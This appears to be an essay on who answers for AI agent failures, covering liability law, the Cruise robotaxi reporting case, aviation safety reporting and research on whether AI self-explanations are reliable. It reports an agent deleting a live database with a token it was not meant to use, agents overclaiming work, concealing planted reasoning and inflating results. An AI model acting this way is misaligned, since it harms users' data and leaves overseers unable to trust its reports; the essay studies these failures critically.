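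The same can be true of an account of the email. An engineer knows that the search tool began matching on surname alone in May. A team leader knows that the agent took over billing queries in June. Neither has heard of the two customers, whose records appear together only in the log. The explanation is spread across the engineer, the team leader and the log, so somebody has to ask the right questions and put it together.

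US courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing what its employees collectively know. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved an instruction to the jury to add up the knowledge of the bank's employees. Without this rule, a company could avoid being treated as knowing something by dividing the work among enough people. Adding up what employees know is less persuasive as proof of intent, since two employees can each know a harmless half of the story without either intending to deceive anyone.

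The idea is harder to apply to logs, because an entry may sit in a database that no one has opened. It would be odd to say that the company knew on Monday what the log contained if nobody looked until Friday. But it could have found out on Monday, so "we don't know" is a poor reply to the customer. American civil procedure has a similar standard. When a company has to name someone to testify on its behalf, that person must prepare to speak about information reasonably available to the company, including events she never witnessed.

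### Official positions and gaps in liability

In late September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes Ferguson's position as a refusal to treat agents as independent actors, and expects the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence to be held responsible.

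Ferguson had sounded more protective of AI companies in 2024, when, as Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC*, he dissented from the commission's settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that the agency was stretching its powers by penalising a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool. His two positions are compatible, because a business that deploys an agent is using it for its own purposes. But they suggest that his warning applies more clearly to businesses that deploy agents than to those that provide them.

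California has put a similar principle into law. Srinivasan (2026) explains that AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The law removes that defence, but it doesn't settle which defendant should pay or require any of them to tell the injured person what happened. Srinivasan adds that the law assumes a simple chain, in which a developer builds the system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it.

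An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how quickly the chain of companies that might have to answer gets complicated. According to Brinsa, a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment in April 2026 when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in a file unrelated to the task and used it to delete the volume that stored the live database. A rental business that wanted to know why could ask PocketOS, which had left the token where the agent could find it. PocketOS could refer the question to Cursor, Cursor could refer it to Anthropic, and any of them could ask why the cloud provider had allowed so much to be deleted with one token.

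Two articles in the online journal *Just Security* argue that the law is not ready for such cases. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do. The Trump administration has also embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this to lead to conflicts over who pays.

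An injured person may find it hard to prove that an AI company is liable. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. A claimant would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while standards for reasonable practice are still emerging. The company knows what it did in each of these areas but the claimant doesn't, so without a proper account she may be unable to show that it was careless.

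Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI fits traditional liability law better than people assume, and the lawyer Ryan Clarkson tells Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can resolve much of the problem. They are probably right about the email, where the company that chose the agent also wrote to the customer. The case is harder when a provider is several contracts away from the injured person, and Rossini finds the worst gaps there.

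### A named person

Whichever company has to answer, an employee will write the reply. Naming her in advance helps because she can't later say that the matter belonged to another department. But demanding an account from her is fair only under certain conditions.

She must know enough about the agent to understand its records. She needs access to those records, some of which may be on the provider's servers, and the authority to question colleagues and to refuse to sign a letter she doesn't believe. She also needs time to do the work. An operator who receives a draft explanation at ten to five and is told to send it by five meets none of these conditions, even if her job description calls her the "responsible person".

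These conditions apply at two different times. Whether she deserves blame for the email depends on what she could have known and done before the agent sent it, while asking her to vouch for an explanation is fair or unfair depending on what she can find out afterwards. An operator who had no chance to stop the email might still be the right person to investigate it if the company gave her two weeks and full access to the logs.

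Companies have a reason to skip these conditions. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, which protects the technology's reputation.

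The death of Elaine Herzberg in 2018 partly fits the description. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Löhr notes that the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But they also criticised Uber's safety practices, including its poor oversight of drivers whose job was to watch a car that mostly drove itself.

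Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that a person can owe an explanation without being at fault. This strict moral answerability, as Kiener calls it, applies to anyone who caused a harm and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener therefore disagrees with the conclusion someone worried about crumple zones might draw, that nobody should have to answer for an event they did not control.

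In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver who has taken every reasonable care runs over a child. He is not to blame, but if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, most people would be appalled. Kiener thinks that the driver must acknowledge his part in the death, explain what happened from his side, and assure the parents that he took care. His answer can be as short as saying that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

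Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that reasons do not disappear when we fail to act on them. A parent who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Likewise, the driver's obligation to avoid hitting pedestrians becomes an obligation to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the family. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of how we judge such cases, not as a proof. It is persuasive about the driver, and it differs from strict liability because evidence that he took care protects him from blame.

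With AI, the same reasoning makes many people answerable. Kiener describes a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up. Its owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole accident, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. On this view, there is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and the problem becomes how to handle it. Kiener suggests that people with more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first.

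Having many answerable people can be nearly as unhelpful as having none when someone needs an account of what happened. Carol can explain her software and Dan can explain his tyres, but neither may know that the two combined to cause the crash. Kiener distinguishes an answerable person, who gives her reasons for what she did, from an eyewitness, who reports what happened, and an injured person usually wants both kinds of account.

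A military case is harder still. Suppose an AI system lists a house as a weapons store, and a commander has twenty seconds to decide whether to approve a strike. She checks that the house is outside the protected zones on her map and approves it. The strike kills a family, and the house contained no weapons. Her superiors order her to report what happened, including the basis for selecting the target.

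Kiener thinks she must answer because she helped to cause the deaths and had a duty to guard against killing civilians. She can say what the screen showed, what she checked, what her orders were and why she went ahead. She may or may not be to blame. The law of war generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available at the time, but an investigator might ask whether she should have refused to decide so quickly.

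But she cannot say why the system selected the house. The data may be classified above her level, and the contractor that built the system may hold the technical records. If the form has a box for the basis of the target and she copies in the system's stated reason, she is vouching for something she cannot check. If an inquiry later finds that the reason was false, her signature will be on the form. A reporting duty can therefore create a moral crumple zone even when everyone involved wants a truthful report.

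It would be fairer to ask her only for the part she knows, and to make the more senior officer who approved the system answer for the rest. He had months to test it, could demand records from the contractor, and could have insisted on more than twenty seconds for each decision. He did not see the strike and may know less about that night than the commander does, but he has the authority to appoint investigators, get them access to the data, and sign their findings. The commander should be free to write "I do not know why the system selected this house" without it counting against her.

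## Why penalties for false statements matter, and when they backfire

A person who can find out what an AI agent did may still prefer not to say. Suppose the operator reads the log and learns that the email went to the wrong customer because she had switched off a check on recipients' names to clear the queue faster. If she admits this, she may lose her job and the company may face a claim. The customer can guess that the operator has a motive to lie, and so has reason to doubt a letter that blames the search tool. A penalty for lying gives the customer more reason to believe the letter, provided the operator thinks she might get caught.

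### Oaths, questions and signatures

A witness in a US court who, under oath, states something important that she does not believe commits perjury and can go to prison for up to five years. Honest mistakes and true but misleading answers are not perjury. In 1966, a lawyer at a bankruptcy hearing asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months, but he didn't mention his own account in Geneva. In 1973, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his perjury conviction because the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

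After that ruling, much depends on cross-examination. A questioner does better by asking for details that she can check elsewhere than by watching how the witness behaves. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed some 200 studies and found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. If the operator swears that she never touched the settings, the customer's lawyer can ask when she last logged in and from which computer, and compare her replies with the company's records.

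US law also punishes lies told without an oath. It is a federal crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material, and a separate crime to falsify a record to obstruct or influence an investigation. Witnesses as well as suspects can break these laws. According to the IRS's *L.A. County Sheriff's deputy pleads guilty to obstructing federal investigation* (2026), the deputy's offence was falsely denying that he saw a businessman threaten a party planner and extort $25,000 from them.

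The signed certificate is the best-known device for companies. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a listed company's chief executive and finance chief to certify in each quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They must also certify that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

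Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under this law. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. His signature showed whom to question, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew about the fraud.

A certificate also gives a regulator something definite to check. US carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), into the process and data behind Tesla's certification of a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal.

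### When lying pays

A simple model shows how penalties and records work together. A speaker gains G if she lies successfully. There is a probability p that somebody catches her, in which case she loses S. If she cares only about the expected result, she will lie when

G > p × S

In an example with invented numbers, the operator loses 100 in pay and standing if she admits that she switched off the check. If she lies and her managers catch her, she loses 400, including the 100 she had hoped to avoid. The break-even value of p, her chance of getting caught, is therefore 100 divided by 400, or 25 per cent. If p is only 10 per cent, her expected loss from lying is 40, which is less than 100, so she does better to lie. If the company starts logging every change to the settings and p rises to 40 per cent, her expected loss is 160, and she does better to admit what she did.

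The customer benefits too. Suppose 20 of 100 operators in this position switched off the check. If those 20 gain by lying, all 100 deny it, so the customer learns nothing from a denial and the chance that her operator did it is still one in five. If they don't gain by lying, they admit it and every denial is true.

Because the model multiplies p, the chance of getting caught, by S, the severity of the penalty, neither can make up for the absence of the other. A perfect log brings p up to 1, but if the agent wrote the explanation and no person answers for it, S is zero and the log deters nobody. A severe penalty also does little to deter a person if no record could ever contradict her. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the chance of getting caught than to how severe the punishment is, so a company that already has somebody answerable should probably put any additional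 money into records.

In the model, the speaker knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. An operator who misreads a timestamp makes no such decision, so a penalty can at most make her check twice. Someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth is harder to deal with. If the law punishes only deliberate falsehood, an operator who never opens the log can sign almost anything without penalty. US courts treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as if she knew it. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule about controls has a similar aim. But someone who is merely careless usually escapes criminal liability.

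Companies may also treat fines as a cost of doing business. Shareholders pay the fine, the employee who wrote the false statement may keep her bonus, and the gain from a lie may far exceed the largest fine the law allows.

### The Cruise robotaxi

Most of these problems arose in the case of Cruise, a self-driving taxi company in which General Motors (GM) held a large majority stake. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, explains in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car failed to detect her underneath it. It then tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet.

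Much of what outsiders know about the next few hours comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. A contractor at the scene saw blood two or three car lengths from where the car finally stopped. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2.14 in the morning, but the system did not notify anyone until 6.28. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman under it, and had messaged colleagues about it at 3.45. Senior executives were preoccupied with the news coverage, which blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan.

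More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed NHTSA by video call at 10.30. It appeared in the notes of a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". The team planned to play the full video and answer questions. The connection faltered, the engineer presenting paused the video at the moment of impact and never restarted it, and nobody described the rest aloud. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file.

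Cruise sent that file at 1.40 in the afternoon. At 2.37 it filed the written report that NHTSA requires within a day of such a crash. On the report form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he had not known about it. Two lawyers who received his draft had attended the morning's call. Before filing, Cruise changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody discussed whether to add the dragging.

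When the ten-day update came due, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news about the incident, particularly about the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning he had no news of her condition. The paralegal thought he meant there was no news about the incident either, and reported that there were no updates. NHTSA's *Consent Order* recounts that Cruise first included the dragging in a report on 3 November, a month after the crash. GM had urged it to do so.

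California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also received a briefing on 3 October. The DMV wrote in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the video its officials saw ended at the car's first stop, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Several Cruise employees recalled that the officials had seen the whole video, with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. Cruise's analysts examined the presenter's computer and found that he had the full video and had shared his screen for over 20 minutes, but they couldn't tell which video he had played. Similarly, the company's incident database recorded which employees had opened it, but not whether they had looked at the photographs from the scene. Investigators had collected more than 205,000 documents, but they still had to ask people what they remembered on both points.

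A Cruise employee also phoned an analyst at the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid passenger services. According to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), he told her only that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance. Cruise maintained that he had offered to show her the full video and that she had declined. A second analyst, Dilgassa (2023), declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise never offered her the video and supplied it on 19 October only because she asked for it.

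The commission ordered Cruise to send representatives to answer questions under oath. It also pointed out that a company can break the commission's rules by leaving out essential facts, even if nobody intended to mislead. That standard is much stricter than perjury law, and Bronston's answer about Zurich would probably have violated it.

Cruise lost its California permits on 24 October 2023. The DMV's reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay the commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024), and NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million. In November, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors agreed to drop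 the charge after three years if the company kept its promises, and their announcement named no individual defendant.

The three payments total about $2.1 million. *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* (Rivard, 2024) reports that more than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016. The fines were about 0.02 per cent of that. Losing its permits surely hurt Cruise far more than the fines did.

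GM had previously paid a much larger sum for failing to disclose a safety defect to the same regulator. The Justice Department announced in 2015 that GM had admitted this failure, and GM linked the defect to 15 deaths. GM forfeited $900 million, according to a Justice Department (2015) court filing. That experience may be why GM pressed Cruise to report the dragging, though one case can't establish this.

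It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise set out to deceive. Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, but ten months later Cruise admitted a charge that included an intent to influence the investigation. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) also notes that the firm's report leaves out GM's internal discussions. There is also some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging.

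Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the incomplete report. Anyone weighing the gain from leaving something out against the likely penalty would have seen that detection was almost certain. A larger fine might therefore have made little difference to that report. Quinn Emanuel found that "There was no captain of the ship", and a rule requiring a senior officer to question the engineers and then sign the report would probably have done more good.

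### When punishment silences people

Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for ensuring that the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. The credit may have been justified, but it gives other employees a reason to keep quiet about their own part in an accident. Some contractors who had been at the scene chose not to talk to Quinn Emanuel after Cruise laid them off.

The main objection to relying on penalties is that they can lead an honest operator to say nothing, and the model can account for this. The operator can lie, tell the truth or stay silent. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that her managers will mistake an honest error in her account for a lie. If the penalty is 400, she expects to lose 20 by speaking. If she would lose only 10 by staying silent, she will stay silent, and raising the penalty to 2,000 gives her even more reason to.

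Punishing the original mistake more heavily also gives her more reason to hide that she switched off the check. If the company promised to cut the penalty for admitting it from 100 to 20, and kept the penalty for lying at 400, the break-even probability would fall from 25 to 5 per cent. Even mediocre records would then make honesty the better choice.

US prosecutors already do something like this. They can compel a reluctant witness to testify by promising not to use her words against her, but the promise does not cover perjury.

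### Aviation's bargain

Aviation has the best-known system of this kind. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but had no established way of warning other airlines.

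The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were unlikely to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details from reports to its Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing what it learns.

A pilot who breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. The violation must have been inadvertent, and she must not have had another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate dishonesty, and the FAA can revoke the licence of a pilot who falsifies her logbook.

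NASA has received more than two million reports. They are good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if the terms are right, but we can't use them to estimate how often mistakes happen, because nobody knows how many pilots don't report theirs. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s for many reasons, and it would be hard to tell how much the programme contributed.

Aviation accidents come under different rules. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators must generally keep witness statements and cockpit voice recordings from being used for other purposes, but a designated authority can release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. These rules give some protection to what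 a witness tells investigators, but they don't make her immune from prosecution for her actions, and police and courts can still conduct their own inquiries.

### Could AI companies do the same?

Ordinary mistakes with AI agents seem well suited to this approach. Many companies use similar agents and probably make similar mistakes, so one operator's report about a disabled check could help hundreds of others. If she sent it to an outside body within ten days, she could keep her job, unless she lied about what she had done.

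The FAA can offer pilots leniency because it controls their licences. AI engineers generally have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear their employer, a confidentiality agreement or a lawsuit, and a regulator can't protect them from any of these without new legislation. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, so a report about an unusual training failure might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. Legal protection against retaliation would probably help their employees more than a NASA-style reporting form.

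Air accident investigators can also take the flight recorders and examine the wreckage, which makes a false report risky. An AI company usually holds its own logs. If it decides what outsiders see, a promise of leniency makes honesty safer but does little to make lying riskier. Any protection should therefore come with a duty to preserve the records and let investigators examine them. It should also cover only the employee's report, because a company that could escape liability by reporting everything would have little reason to prevent harm.

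Even a good confidential reporting scheme would leave the customer in the email case without an answer. Confidentiality makes people willing to report, but because of it she might never see the report about her own data. Other companies would learn to leave the check switched on, but she would still need a letter from the company, signed by someone who faces a penalty for knowingly false statements.

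## Whether an AI system's own explanation can be relied on

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a car rental software company, deleted the company's live database with one command in about nine seconds. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked why, the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." It said it had guessed instead of verifying, had run a destructive command without being asked, and had not understood the command before running it.

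Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, presented this reply as the agent "on the record". Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, likewise wrote that the model had "later confessed". An item in The Verge, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, was more careful and advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot.

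### What the confession added

Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, had its own partial view of the event. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway received a properly authenticated request to delete one production volume, with an access token that was valid for everything in the account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent by a program, as this one was, took effect at once.

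According to Crane, after hitting the login problem in the test environment, the agent used a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains. PocketOS didn't know the token could delete anything. Crane also wrote that every Railway token had full permissions and that the backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab disputes both points, saying that narrower tokens existed, though Railway had not made the choice obvious, and that the backups only looked unavailable. Railway has since recovered the data. The machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, records "significant data loss" and does not mention the recovery.

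Only the agent could be the source for the claim that it had guessed the deletion would affect nothing outside the test environment. Crane and Abdelwahab both write that it decided to delete the volume to fix something else, but Railway's servers could have recorded only a request, not a decision. Crane may have seen the motive in the agent's earlier steps, but his post reproduces the command and the confession, not what came between them. Two accounts that look independent may both repeat a motive the agent supplied afterwards.

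The confession is also a poor guide to what was at fault. The passage that Crane quotes does not mention the token's excessive powers or the missing 48-hour delay, which was the first thing Railway changed. The agent also accused itself of breaking a rule about commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, but the deletion was not a git command. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone who had just watched a chatbot take part in a major mistake could expect it to divide the blame accurately.

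### A second model in the dock

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text from all the text before it. When Crane asked his question, that text was the session transcript, which included the rules, the failed login, the token, the delete command and an unhappy owner's demand for a reason. An apology that lists the broken rules is a very natural continuation. Nothing in the process requires the model to look up what caused the command.

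Suppose someone gives the same transcript to a different company's model, formatted so that the delete command appears to be that model's own earlier work. The second model has deleted nothing, but if asked why it deleted the database, it would probably write much the same confession, because everything the confession draws on is in the transcript. An engineer who had never heard of PocketOS could also write it from the transcript.

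It would not follow that the first model has no access to the cause of what it did. As a model continues a long text, it can draw on the results of computations it made while processing earlier parts, including the point at which it wrote the command. Something about the real cause might carry over. But the confession is no evidence that it did if a model without those results would write the same thing. The usual rule for weighing evidence makes this exact. Let C be the confession, A the hypothesis that the agent took the volume for a test volume, and B the hypothesis that it never distinguished test volumes from live ones at all. Then

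P(A | C) / P(B | C) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(C | A) / P(C | B)]

If the transcript alone determines what the agent writes, C is equally likely under A and B, so the last fraction is 1 and the reader should be no surer of A than before.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, came close to running this experiment. They gave agents 365 tasks in which the finished work was correct, then sent a message blaming that work for a later problem. The agent had either done and checked the work itself in the same session or inherited it with notes on why it was right. In one inherited task, a teammate complained that the totals were wrong because of "your money-math change". The agent could not settle the accusation from the files it had, so it should have left the work alone and asked for evidence.

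The 14 models accepted the false blame, at least partly, in 3.5 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5) to 68.7 per cent (Qwen-3.5-9B) of runs. Ten of the 14 accepted more blame for work they had just done than for work they had inherited. If agents had a privileged view of their own conduct, they should have defended their own work better. The evidence is indirect, since the accusations concerned the effects of the work more than the reasons for it.

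How strongly a confession indicates fault depends heavily on these rates. If half of all accusations are justified and an agent admits nine in ten of its real faults, a confession makes it about 96 per cent likely that the agent was at fault when the false-confession rate is the lowest of these. At the highest rate, the likelihood is about 57 per cent, only slightly above the 50 per cent before the agent was asked.

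Models differ just as much when the question is about their character. *Did you lie?* (2026) includes a test of models on traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to each of four traits on seven or eight questions out of 40, while two Qwen models did so on one question at most. (Llama may of course invent citations without any special training.)

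### Lies, confabulations and errors

Suppose the agent in the email case says that its search tool matched the two customers by surname, and this is false. It would be a lie if the agent had information pointing to another cause and wrote this to mislead. It would be an error if the agent misread the right log entry. It would be a confabulation if the agent had no information about the cause and produced a plausible one anyway. Neurologists use that word when patients fill gaps in their memory with stories they sincerely believe.

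How to prevent false explanations depends on why they are false. Better records can correct an error, and training that rewards honesty might discourage a lie. If a model has no access to the cause of its behavior, neither remedy provides that access, and the best the model could do is report that it can't identify the cause.

Whether a model can lie depends on whether it has beliefs and intentions, which is as disputed as whether it can assert anything. Without settling that question, an investigator can still check whether the correct information was in the text the model was working from, which helps distinguish a mistake from something closer to a lie.

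### Reasoning written in advance

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text has an advantage over a confession because it exists before the act and can influence it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether the reasoning influences the answer and whether models report that influence. They asked three models for 50 lists, each with one name that appeared more than 99 per cent of the time, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. In the Einstein example, the extreme version was a decision to leave him out because he was human and the model hated humans, while the mild version cited the misuse of his name by pseudoscientific groups.

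The planted sentences made the models more likely to omit the expected name. With the extreme version, the name still appeared in 26 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8 per cent of those from each of two Qwen models. The researchers then asked each model why it had left the name out. After the extreme version, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the planted reason in 5.1 per cent of replies, the larger Qwen model in 17.9 per cent and the smaller in 1.0 per cent. In other replies, the models tended to offer respectable reasons, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists.

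Disclosure was higher after the mild hints, at 35, 71 and 14 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's figure may be too low because, by their description, Hao and colleagues asked the question after every list. That includes the 44 per cent of its mild-hint lists that still had the expected name and so had no omission to explain. Counting only the lists that changed could raise its disclosure rate above 60 per cent. The low rates after the extreme hints cannot be explained this way. Hao and colleagues also found that patterns of internal activity associated with deception and flattery were strong while the models invented their reasons. The models may therefore have been doing something closer to lying than to confabulating, although such patterns are a rough guide to what a model is doing.

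All three models are old by now, and the reasoning was planted. The best-known result in this area is even older. In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints to the answers into test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Both are early reasoning models, so these figures are weak evidence about the systems companies use today.

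More recent models are good at acknowledging an influence when it is explicit. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed one fact in a decision about whether to go ahead with a deployment and examined the model's new rationale. The four models mentioned the change in 97 to 100 per cent of rationales when a cost was removed, and in 84 to 100 per cent when the possible harm was made more severe. But acknowledgement varied sharply with the type of change. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which written reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to get the task right. The written steps of a long calculation are therefore more trustworthy than a paragraph explaining a choice the model could have made without writing it. The decision to delete a volume looks more like a choice of that kind.

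### Reports of work done

An agent is better placed to say what it did than why it did it, because its transcript records its actions. Even so, its account of what it did is often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service, and compared each model's final report with the files it had opened. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened.

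In 52.8 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5 per cent it did not mention the gap. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Lack of access does not explain these reports, because every set of files was small enough for the model to process in full and its transcript showed what it had skipped. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects the researchers had planted, 58 per cent compared with 32 per cent for agents that opened every file.

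Smyth and colleagues deliberately made these tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The figure for ordinary work is lower but still troubling. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of them.

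Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them. Given Mao and colleagues' results, an agent's withdrawal proves little by itself, but Yang and colleagues checked these claims against the records too, and set aside another 56 that they could not settle from the records. Most of the 339 exaggerated what the work had achieved. Twenty-five stated a cause as fact when nobody had established it. In one case, a developer's audio program was silent, and an assessment the agent had delegated suggested that a certain component might not be receiving sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component carried no audio. Later tests did not single out that component as the cause.

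A research report can mislead by omitting or playing down facts, even if every sentence in it is true. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing to invent a training technique. Neither came close to the human method Epoch used for comparison. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them.

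Both models also overstated how new their methods were. GPT-6 Astra later scored higher by partly rebuilding the human technique, which it had evidently encountered in training, and its write-up did not mention that either. Owen and Bye leave open whether the inflated scores reflect cheating, confusion or incoherence. The effect on a reader of the write-up is the same in each case, and it resembles that of Cruise's report to NHTSA, where the problem was what the company left out.

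### Training models to confess

One explanation is that training rewards work that looks finished. A model that admits a gap may score lower than one that hides it if the grader can't tell the difference. OpenAI proposes rewarding honesty separately from performance on the task. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version, tried on GPT-5 Thinking, in which the model does its task and then writes a "confession" reporting any instructions it broke or shortcuts it took. The confession is rewarded only for honesty. OpenAI's researchers compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever it gained from the misconduct. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reported, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases.

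That is encouraging for the kind of fault Epoch found, where the model leaves out relevant facts that are in the transcript. An agent's report would be more useful if it added that the agent had skipped nine files. Ordinary reports are still not reliable. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI had earlier trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure, yet the GPT-5.6 models, released later, gave misleading reports on 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews. This is not direct evidence against confessions, because that training used a different method and nobody asked the GPT-5.6 models for a separate confession.

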